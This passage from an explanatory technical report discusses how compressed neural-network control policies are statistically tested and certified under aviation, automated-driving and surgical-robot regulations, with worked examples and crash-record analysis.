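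The runs must also be independent. Suppose an engineer tests the stopping vehicle ten times a day for 46 days, and the weather each day determines whether all ten runs succeed or fail. The 460 runs then carry only as much information as 46. If all succeed, the engineer can conclude with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is at most 9.5%, rather than at most 1%. In *CORE-RL*, the simulator starts each episode from a fresh random state to avoid this dependence.

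Perhaps the easiest mistake to make is changing a policy after it fails its test and repeating the same test until a version passes. If each version fails 1% of the time, each has about a 1% chance of passing all 459 runs. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 18%. The procedure as a whole therefore no longer provides the 99% confidence stated on the final certificate.

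The remedy is to divide δ among the planned tests, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With 20 versions, each test uses a δ of 0.05% and requires 757 failure-free runs instead of 459. The extra testing is modest, but the engineer has to count every attempt, including unreported ones. Each version also needs newly drawn scenarios. If the engineer repairs the policy until it passes the old ones, the test shows only that those particular failures are gone.

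*CORE-RL* applies this correction across the nine noise settings in each grid, and it changed the car policy's result. A single test at 90% confidence would have given an upper limit of about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. Even with the correction, the policy passed at two settings that added noise to its actions, with limits of 4.9% and 4.8%. The noise probably did not make the policy safer, because its failure rate is so close to the threshold that chance can decide the result.

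### A compressed policy is a new test subject

The p in the sample-size formula is the failure rate of the network that the engineer tested, so the reference policy's successful runs do not count towards the n runs that the compressed policy needs.

The earlier evidence can still help if the engineer can limit how often compression causes a new failure. If the reference policy fails in at most a fraction p of scenarios, and the compressed policy fails where the reference succeeds in at most a fraction q, then the compressed policy fails in at most p + q. Suppose the reference policy has passed 459 runs, and the engineer then runs both policies in 459 new scenarios and finds no new failures. Each test supports a limit of 1% with 99% confidence, so together they support a limit of 2% with 98% confidence. But if the compressed policy succeeded in all 459 new scenarios, those runs alone would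 support a limit of 1% with 99% confidence.

Testing the compressed policy directly is therefore usually better when the tests are equally easy to run. The comparison is more useful when the original evidence came from costly physical trials, or when compression provably cannot change the outcome, which makes q zero.

Engineers often try several pruning levels or bit widths and keep the smallest network that passes. Each version is a separate attempt, so the correction for repeated testing applies here too. With 20 compressed versions to choose from, each must complete 757 runs without a failure, even if the reference policy has already passed.

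## What is asked of aircraft systems and air traffic control

No practical amount of testing can show that software fails less than once in a billion flight hours, so aviation authorities rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed it. For a conventional program, the engineers show that the code implements written requirements and that their tests exercised all of it. Trained weights do not fit this scheme. Authorities in Europe and the United States are working on a replacement, and the European guidance already has specific objectives for pruned and quantized networks. Much of the remaining guidance is still in draft, and the authorities have mostly left policies trained by reinforcement learning for later.

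### How authorities approve conventional avionics software

The standards bodies RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe publish the same standard for airborne software, as DO-178C and ED-12C respectively. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a means of compliance, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

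Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. This effect sets the assurance level, which determines how much evidence they need. Part of that evidence is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and every outcome of every decision, with each condition shown to affect its decision independently |
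| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

For levels A to C, engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements and write code from those. They must trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to the code that implements it. At level D, they test the software against its high-level requirements but do not have to trace the source code.

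The tests come from the requirements too. They include abnormal conditions such as equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. A tool records which code the tests execute. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

### Where trained weights break the chain

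Suppose a hand-written program controlled the stopping vehicle, and a stray line in it added 3(v − 15) to the acceleration whenever the speed v exceeded 15 metres per second. An engineer tracing each line of code to a requirement would find none for this one. If no test exceeded that speed, the coverage tool would also show that the line had never run. Either check could catch the mistake before the vehicle went into use.

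The extra hidden unit from the earlier example, h₃ = max(0, v − 15), has the same effect, but neither check detects it. The program for a network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU to each unit in turn. The extra unit adds a few numbers to the list of weights but no code. A single test at 11 metres and 6 metres per second runs the whole loop and produces both outcomes of the ReLU, because h₁ is positive while h₂ and h₃ are zero. The tool would report full coverage after this one test, even by the level A measure, although the network had not been tested above 15 metres per second. Bezzecchi and colleagues make the same point about neural networks in general.

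EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE International set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation in 2019. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews the existing standards for airborne and ground systems and outlines what a new one would need. The committee's later presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises how trained models differ from conventional software. A trained model takes its behaviour from data rather than from requirements and models that people write. Nobody can directly understand the design of a complex trained model, whereas people design conventional software so that others can understand and audit it. Engineers also cannot directly trace individual weights to a function that the aircraft needs, as they can with source code.

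Engineers can still trace and test the loop that runs the network in the usual way, because it has clear requirements, such as multiplying two lists of numbers correctly. They can therefore show that the installed program computes exactly what its weights specify. But a badly pruned network would also pass that check, because the program would still compute what the weights specify, even when that is the wrong action.

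### EASA's learning assurance

EASA proposes to fill the gap with what it calls learning assurance. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected. The resulting component must meet its requirements, perform well on data it has not seen and withstand disturbances. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, gives the details. It is non-binding guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual projects through special conditions.

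Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. In the first half, engineers prepare the data, then train and verify the model (the reference policy). In the second, they turn the trained model into the program that will run on the aircraft (the installed policy, which EASA calls the inference model) and verify it again.

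Much of the work in the first half concerns data. Engineers define the operational design domain and check that the data sets represent it. If the stopping vehicle's domain included speeds up to 20 metres per second, this check should reveal that the training data ended at 15, exposing the gap in which h₃ could go wrong even if nobody had found h₃. Engineers must also test the trained model against its requirements, check that sensor noise does not disrupt its outputs, and test it in adverse conditions and on inputs from outside the domain. Another objective is a quantified limit on how much performance may drop on unseen data.

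EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct output, only up to assurance level C. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses examples without those outputs, only up to level D. EASA also does not let applicants use protections elsewhere in the system to justify a lower assurance level for a trained component. A policy whose failure could destroy the aircraft is therefore outside the present guidance, whatever its test results.

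How much authority the system has also matters. At AI Level 1, the system supports a person who makes and carries out the decisions. At Level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person supervises and can override it. Issue 02 covers these two levels and leaves Level 3 for later. Level 3 systems have full authority to act, either under remote monitoring or with nobody involved. A policy that flies an unmanned aircraft by itself would usually fall under Level 3.

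An applicant who follows Issue 02 still has to choose the methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

Formal rules are following in stages. EASA's first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It responds to the EU's AI Act with general specifications for trustworthy AI. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a planned second proposal that would apply these specifications to the rules for each area of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA was moving towards those area-specific requirements.

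Product approvals have been slow to arrive. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* later reported that EASA's AI programme manager said a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026. Both were forecasts and don't show that any product was approved.

### What EASA asks for after conversion, pruning or quantization

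Issue 02 names pruning and quantization explicitly. The relevant objectives start with LM, for learning management, or IMP, for implementation.

| Objective | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| LM-06 | Document any change made after training that may affect the model's behaviour, such as pruning or quantization, and assess its impact |
| IMP-01 | Set requirements for the installed model, including its memory, its longest execution time and the permitted difference between its outputs and the trained model's |
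| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimization, along with the tools and hardware needed to make it, and validate its effect |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no change has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess how differences between the training computer and the verification platform could affect the model |
| IMP-08 | Measure the installed model's performance on the test data and explain any divergence from the trained model's |
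| IMP-09 | Verify that the installed model is stable when its inputs fluctuate |
| IMP-10 | Verify that it is robust in adverse conditions |
| IMP-11 | Test it against its requirements after integration |

These objectives separate changes that affect the network's behaviour from those that do not. Conversion, in EASA's sense, should not change behaviour. For example, engineers can delete data used only by the training program and save the network in another file format. An optimization may go ahead during implementation if it does not affect behaviour or performance beyond the tolerance set under IMP-01. Otherwise it must return to the learning stage, where engineers assess it under LM-06 and verify the resulting model.

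Quantization can count as either kind of change. EASA gives it as an example of a change that may affect behaviour, but also lists the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, among the changes allowed during implementation. Suppose the tolerance η for the stopping vehicle is 0.5 m/s². The 8-bit version differs from the reference by at most 0.4 m/s² at distances up to 50 metres, so it could be treated as an implementation change. The 4-bit version differs by almost 2 m/s² at 11 metres, so it would have to return to an earlier stage.

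The applicant should derive η from the safety assessment before compressing the network, because an applicant who chose η after measuring the error could make almost any compressed network pass.

LM-06 covers only changes made after training, so it does not apply to quantization-aware training. A network trained this way still has to meet the ordinary learning objectives. The applicant would also have to check the step from simulated rounding during training to integer arithmetic on the aircraft.

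EASA does not supply a fixed list of properties that compression must preserve. Under IMP-06, the applicant draws up the list and then verifies each property, and EASA expects that this will require specific methods such as formal proof. For the stopping vehicle, the list might include three properties:

- The policy never commands acceleration when the vehicle is too fast for the distance left.
- It commands acceleration when the vehicle is stationary with room to move forward.
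- Its output stays within η of the reference policy's output throughout the operational design domain.

The pruned version without h₂ has the first property but not the second. If the applicant had listed only the first property and tested only on recordings of braking, IMP-06 and IMP-08 would both appear satisfied. The usefulness of the objective therefore depends on how complete the list of properties is.

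Even after engineers show that the model's properties have survived, IMP-08 to IMP-11 require them to repeat the main performance, stability, robustness and requirements tests on the installed model. IMP-07 does not apply if they verify all the model's properties on the target computer, because no platform differences are then left to explain. For a small policy, this complete verification may be easier than explaining each difference.

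Neither an output tolerance nor a fixed set of test data covers the closed loop. Closed-loop evidence fits most naturally under IMP-11, which calls for tests on the target computer and within the surrounding subsystem, with representative connections to sensors and other equipment. The applicant would need a requirement for the whole manoeuvre, such as stopping between 0 and 2 metres before the line.

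EASA expects existing guidance to cover ordinary software and several kinds of custom chip, but says graphics processors and other AI accelerators need their own guidance, partly because their timing can be hard to predict. Compression could therefore make certification easier if it allows a policy to run on a conventional processor. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that moving an approved model to a different computer would require a new impact analysis, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

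### The FAA roadmap and a shared standard

The FAA has started with individual projects rather than general guidance. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its approach as using existing processes where they work and starting with less critical functions. The FAA also distinguishes learned systems, which no longer change once in use, from learning systems, which continue to change. Initial approvals are for learned systems only.

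Where existing methods do not fit, the FAA and the applicant use a document called an issue paper to agree on the evidence. Collins Aerospace did this for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance.

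This precedent is useful for small networks but limited. The function is level D, so DO-178C did not require structural coverage or tracing to source code, which trained weights cannot provide. The pilot also decides whether to follow the advice. A policy that controls the aircraft directly would have to meet both requirements, and no pilot would decide whether to follow its output.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has said it expects applicants to set requirements for characteristics that include the model's precision, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The applicant then has to show that the deployed system meets those requirements, so an applicant who deploys a compressed policy has to measure the compressed version.

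While the stopping vehicle brakes, an error of half a metre in the distance changes the 8-bit policy's command by 0.63 m/s² but leaves the 2-bit policy's command unchanged. The 2-bit policy's command does not depend on distance at all, so this result could be mistaken for perfect stability.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard that both authorities could recognise, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It uses the same W-shaped process as EASA and leaves DO-178C in place for the code. Before applying DO-178C, engineers must ensure that the trained model keeps its performance characteristics when they transfer it to the actual system or software architecture. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers cannot verify this on an isolated software or hardware item and must assess it after integration.

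The standard is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover nothing above level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the draft emphasizes the development process over the deployed product. That concern seems well founded for compressed policies, because even perfect records of how engineers trained the reference policy would provide little information about the network after pruning.

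### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Many of the policies described so far were trained by reinforcement learning, which neither Issue 02 nor the first issue of ED-324 covers. Issue 02 concentrates on supervised learning, with some objectives for unsupervised learning. The draft of ED-324 covers only supervised models that stay fixed in use, so it excludes these policies even if their weights never change after installation.

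A practical reason for excluding reinforcement learning is that many of the objectives for supervised learning rely on labelled test data, in which each input has a correct output. Reinforcement learning has rewards instead of labels, and the best action in one state depends on what the policy will do later. An applicant could instead test the policy on randomly drawn episodes and bound its probability of failure, but would have to persuade the authority that the simulator and the definition of failure were adequate.

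Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper begins to fill the gap by adding reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) published it in June 2026, seven months after the first rulemaking proposal, and opened it for comment until 12 August. ED-324 is further from covering reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a study, due by 30 June 2027, of what the standard lacks, and the committee has left the subject itself to a second issue. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning systems does not exclude a fixed policy of this kind, but the applicant would have to agree on the evidence with the FAA case by case.

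Distillation trains the student by supervised learning, even if the teacher learned by reinforcement learning. An applicant who used it to get round the exclusion would still need evidence that the teacher behaves safely, because the student's labels are correct only if the teacher's actions are. Imitation would also still carry the risk of growing errors.

For now, a developer who wants to install such a policy on an aircraft should plan on negotiating the requirements with the authority early.

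### Air traffic control

The software that air traffic controllers use on the ground has its own approval process. In the EU, Regulation 2017/373 requires the service provider to assess the safety of a change before making it. The assessment covers people and procedures as well as equipment, and the authority can choose to review it. SAE International and EUROCAE list DO-278/ED-109 and ED-153 as the counterparts of DO-178C for this software. DO-278 uses assurance levels (ALs) and ED-153 uses software assurance levels (SWALs), with 1 the strictest in both.

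EASA's Issue 02, including its objectives on compression, also applies to ground systems. EASA will not initially accept trained components at AL 3 or SWAL 2, although the draft standard ED-324 covers both. A developer could therefore follow ED-324 in full and still have a system that EASA will not yet accept. Ground computers have fewer limits on weight and power than a small drone, so there is usually less reason to compress their networks.

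Most learned tools in air traffic control advise the controller, and EASA's 2026 overview describes the current work as assistance to controllers. One example in Issue 02 predicts how fast aircraft will climb or descend, which improves forecasts of their paths. Another supports the spacing of aircraft arriving at a runway. These tools supply a prediction or a recommended gap, and the controller decides what to tell the pilot, but errors can still cause harm. EASA warns that people can trust a system too much and that placing a human in the loop is not enough. If controllers nearly always follow a recommendation, the tool comes close to acting as a policy.

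Project Bluebird in the UK is developing AI agents that decide on instructions and issue them to simulated aircraft in a digital copy of UK airspace. Its longer-term aim is to run live trials alongside human controllers. The partners are NATS (the country's main air traffic control provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter.

In a shadow trial, the agent receives live traffic data and issues instructions, but the aircraft follow only the human controller. Such a trial can reveal bad decisions without putting anyone at risk. It cannot test the closed loop, because the agent's instructions never affect the traffic it has to handle next. Closed-loop evidence has to come from simulation until an authority allows the agent to control real aircraft.

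## What is asked of automated driving

Cars have no single standard equivalent to DO-178C, and no rule like EASA's keeps trained networks out of their most critical functions. Car makers use several voluntary standards, each addressing a different source of danger. European law requires authorities to approve a driverless vehicle before it can drive itself on public roads. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts after a problem appears.

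### Four standards and one missed pedestrian

Suppose a driverless vehicle fails to brake for a pedestrian crossing the road at night. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, applies if a fault caused the failure. For example, a memory error might flip one bit of a stored weight, which in an 8-bit network can change the weight from 63 grid steps to −65.

Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent it. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the strictest. Failing to detect a pedestrian who is crossing a city street would normally be level D, because the pedestrian could die, people cross city streets often and nobody is at the wheel to brake. For level D, the standard suggests keeping dangerous random hardware failures below one per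 100 million hours.

A vehicle can meet that target and still fail to detect the pedestrian with all its hardware working. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which arise without a fault. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier path, so it could not predict where she was going. Under ISO 21448, engineers test the conditions known to trigger such failures and search for others. A compressed network that fails to detect pedestrians whom the reference network would have detected probably falls under ISO 21448 too, because it is running as its engineers built it.

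ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the road-vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. A network may miss a pedestrian, for example, because its training images showed few people at night. Engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 therefore set safety requirements for the learned component, check that its data represent the operational design domain, and plan how to monitor it in use.

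UL 4600 covers the safety case, the structured argument that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe. One claim might be that the vehicle avoids pedestrians at night on lit roads. The evidence would include the hardware analysis from ISO 26262, the tests from ISO 21448 and the data checks from ISO/PAS 8800. An independent assessor looks for gaps in the argument, but the standard sets no minimum level of driving performance.

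None of the four standards gives a numerical limit on how far the network on the vehicle's computer may differ from the trained one, so the developer has to justify a limit. Compression counts as a change in the safety case, so the developer must find every claim that rests on tests of the reference network and show that it still holds for the compressed one. EASA's objectives for pruned and quantized models are more explicit, and a car developer could reasonably borrow them.

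### Type approval in the EU

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers driverless vehicles in defined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It requires both functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, and operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as a missed detection. Functional safety corresponds to ISO 26262 and operational safety to ISO 21448.

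Its requirements for pedestrians are specific. On urban and rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The regulation also sets the shortest time to collision, t, at which a vehicle must still avoid someone who enters its lane, provided that the person was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Its values follow the formula

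t = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the vehicle's speed relative to the person, β is its braking deceleration, ρ is the time it takes to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For a vehicle whose occupants are all seated and belted, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 s and τ is 0.3 s. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), t is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 s.

Suppose a compressed network recognises the pedestrian a tenth of a second later than the reference network. The vehicle travels another 1.7 metres before it brakes. If it would otherwise have stopped just short of the pedestrian, it now hits them at about 16 km/h. At ten images a second, the two networks disagree on only one image. Comparing their average accuracy would barely show this difference, so the braking test has to use the installed network.

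The listed scenarios are a minimum. The maker must also identify other reasonably foreseeable situations, including component failures, and document how the vehicle handles them. The approval authority audits the maker's safety management, checks the safety argument, runs its own tests and assesses whether the maker's simulations are credible.

The maker sets the acceptance criteria. The European Commission suggests an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which at 25 miles per hour is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate by driving alone, at 95% confidence, would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles running day and night. Approval therefore has to rest largely on the argument and the other tests. The maker remains responsible for safety after approval.

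The EU also limits how many driverless vehicles can enter service, through a small-series scheme that allows 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift the limit for automated valet parking first. It caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the vehicle to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path.

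### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation voted for one set of technical rules for self-driving cars under two international agreements, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the 1958 agreement, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185, and countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals.

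After the vote, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, in a notice of 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around 30 January 2027. This process will take longer than the period of about a month that UN News (2026) had expected. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes the transfer into EU law (European Commission, 2025).

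According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the UN proposal, manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor vehicles in service. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules do not prescribe a single performance measure. This leaves room for different designs, but two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. That matters because, under mutual recognition, a vehicle approved by the more lenient authority can also be sold in the other's country. The UN group is preparing a guidance document to reduce such differences.

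The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. China has since published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

### The UK and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before use. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government can fine that company or suspend the authorisation, and inspectors can investigate incidents. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring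 2026.

US makers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, but none of those standards tests how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls. States can require their own permits, as California does. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked how the UN rules might relate to future US action. In July 2026, the agency also began updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. The guidance is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory working papers.

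| Rules | Before use | After the vehicle enters service |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the vehicle type | The maker monitors and reports on safety |
| UN Regulation No. 185, once in force | An authority approves the vehicle type | The maker monitors and reports on safety |
| UK, once the scheme is fully in force | The government authorises the vehicle | The government investigates, fines or suspends |
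| US federal law | The maker certifies the vehicle, with no standard for automated driving | NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates and can order recalls |

Even regulatory systems based on prior approval require only enough evidence to persuade an assessor that the remaining risk is reasonable. They do not require a proof, or a failure probability with a stated confidence.

### When a software update reopens approval

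A manufacturer can send a newly compressed network to vehicles already on the road as a software update. The EU rules for driverless vehicles apply UN Regulation No. 156, which requires the manufacturer to assess whether each update affects an approved system. If an update changes the characteristics or performance on which the approval is based, the manufacturer must return to the authority for an extension or a new approval, which an update to the music player would not need.

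The approval-relevant software also has an identification number. When the vehicle records a collision or an emergency manoeuvre, the record must show which software was running. An investigator can then tell whether a crash happened before or after the software was compressed, provided the maker gave the compressed version a new number.

Replacing the pedestrian detector with a smaller one would probably reopen the approval, because it could change the results of the braking tests. Saving the same network in another file format should not reopen it. An 8-bit version whose outputs differ slightly from the original's is harder to classify. The EU rules set no output tolerance η for deciding such cases, and GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the subjects left for a second phase of the UN rules. Draft proposals for that phase are due by January 2029.

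Regulators could make updates easier or require makers to document them more closely. A Dutch proposal from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require makers to run an audited AI management system covering data, testing and changes, so that model updates would not need re-approval. Makers could then correct a dangerous network faster, but safety would depend heavily on their own comparison of the old and new versions. A separate proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026), would require makers to report which hardware and software affect performance under 13 existing regulations, including those on braking and steering.

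The US does not require federal approval for either the original network or the compressed one, so a manufacturer can install the compressed network as soon as it is satisfied with it. If that network proves defective, the manufacturer may be able to carry out the recall with another software update.

### What fleet crash records show

Waymo has published the strongest fleet evidence so far. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of the company's driverless taxis up to January 2025 with human crash rates for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas. The taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected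 serious injury or death.

These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check the counts. The crash figures for human drivers are less certain, because drivers do not report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate the missing ones. The results apply only to the areas and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate.

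The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the human fatality rate that RAND used, a fleet would have 1.9 deaths on average over the 170.7 million miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, and a 16% chance of having none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore not show, at 95% confidence, that the taxis had a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

The record also does not establish the safety of the next software version. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would need more than two and a half years to cover RAND's 275-million-mile minimum with a single version. Some defects also do not appear in injury statistics. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its taxis had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, although nobody had been hurt.

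Near misses are more frequent than crashes and could reveal a change sooner. Researchers tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an October 2026 European Commission presentation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures might work differently for an automated vehicle, which can react faster and safely follow more closely.

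### Separate modules and end-to-end networks

Many driving systems consist of separate modules. One detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans a path for the controller to follow. Engineers can test the detector on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. After compressing the detector, they can count the pedestrians that the reference detector finds and the compressed one misses. If the vehicle later hits someone, its records may show which module failed.

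Good results for each module do not ensure that the vehicle is safe. Suppose the planner reacts to a pedestrian only after detections in three consecutive images, and compression lowers the detection rate per image from 99% to 97%. If errors are independent, the chance that the planner cannot react after the first three images almost triples, from 3.0% to 8.7%.

An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera input into steering and braking. According to Japan's proposal to the UN group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, such systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. They also avoid hand-written links between modules, such as the one that discarded the pedestrian's path in the Uber crash. But Japan is concerned that people cannot easily see how the network reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. The last problem is especially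 serious under US federal law, which relies on finding defects after vehicles enter service.

Compression is harder to check in an end-to-end network because the network may have no separate output for "pedestrian". Developers can add one for testing, but the network's braking may not depend on it. Engineers then have to compare the steering and braking of the original and compressed networks, and test whole manoeuvres with the compressed network in control.

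Japan proposes that the UN group first identify the problems specific to end-to-end systems, then decide whether those systems need their own requirements. The subject is listed for the second phase, so the first version of the UN rules applies the same safety case and tests to both designs.

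## What is asked of surgical and warehouse robots

Most surgical and warehouse robots have an outside protection that a driverless car lacks. A surgeon supervises the surgical robot, and a separate safety system can stop the warehouse robot whatever its policy commands. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel, and stopping in traffic can itself be dangerous. The surgeon and the safety system reduce what a developer has to prove about the policy, and regulators rely on them heavily.

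### Levels of autonomy in surgery

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They found 49 and sorted them by how much each robot decides and does for itself.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
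| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and acts under supervision | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The widely used da Vinci robot is at level 1 because the surgeon controls all its movements. The TSolution One is at level 3. It plans how to shape a patient's bone for an implant, then mills the bone while the surgeon watches.

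Other scales use different numbers. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* puts the da Vinci at level 0, and *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4. Risk also depends on the procedure, so a robot's level is a poor measure of it. One of the three level 3 robots extracts hair follicles, where a mistake matters much less than one beside an artery.

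Most of this autonomy comes from conventional programs. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, which use it to help with tasks such as moving the camera and measuring distances. They advertised it on their websites for three more, although the FDA's summaries of those robots did not mention it. Clinical test data accompanied only 19 of the robots, including all three at level 3.

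### The SRT-H gallbladder experiment

Research systems have gone further. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2025) describes a learned policy that performed part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs. In 17 steps, the robot had to clip the duct and artery attached to the gallbladder and cut them between the clips.

The policy controls a da Vinci robot with two networks. Every three seconds, one network, the planner, takes the five latest images from the main camera and outputs an instruction in words, such as to place the next clip. The other network turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. If the planner detects a mistake, it outputs a correction instead, such as to move the left gripper closer.

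Both networks learned by imitation. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers and then showed how to recover. These recordings help limit the growing errors that imitation learning is prone to.

Kim and colleagues then tested the policy on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It completed every step on all eight without a surgeon's help, correcting itself about six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the paper, reports that the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

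This is a strong result for a research system, but it is not evidence that the robot is safe for patients. By the earlier calculation, eight successes out of eight are consistent with a failure probability of up to 31% at 95% confidence. Counting steps instead of organs gives the same bound. If all 136 steps were independent, their success would limit the failure probability to 2.2% per step, which compounds to 31% over a 17-step procedure. For 99% of procedures to succeed, each step would have to succeed 99.94% of the time.

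The organs also came from dead animals, so the robot did not have to cope with bleeding or breathing. Its wrist cameras are too bulky for the small openings in keyhole surgery. An earlier robot, STAR, operated on four live pigs, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

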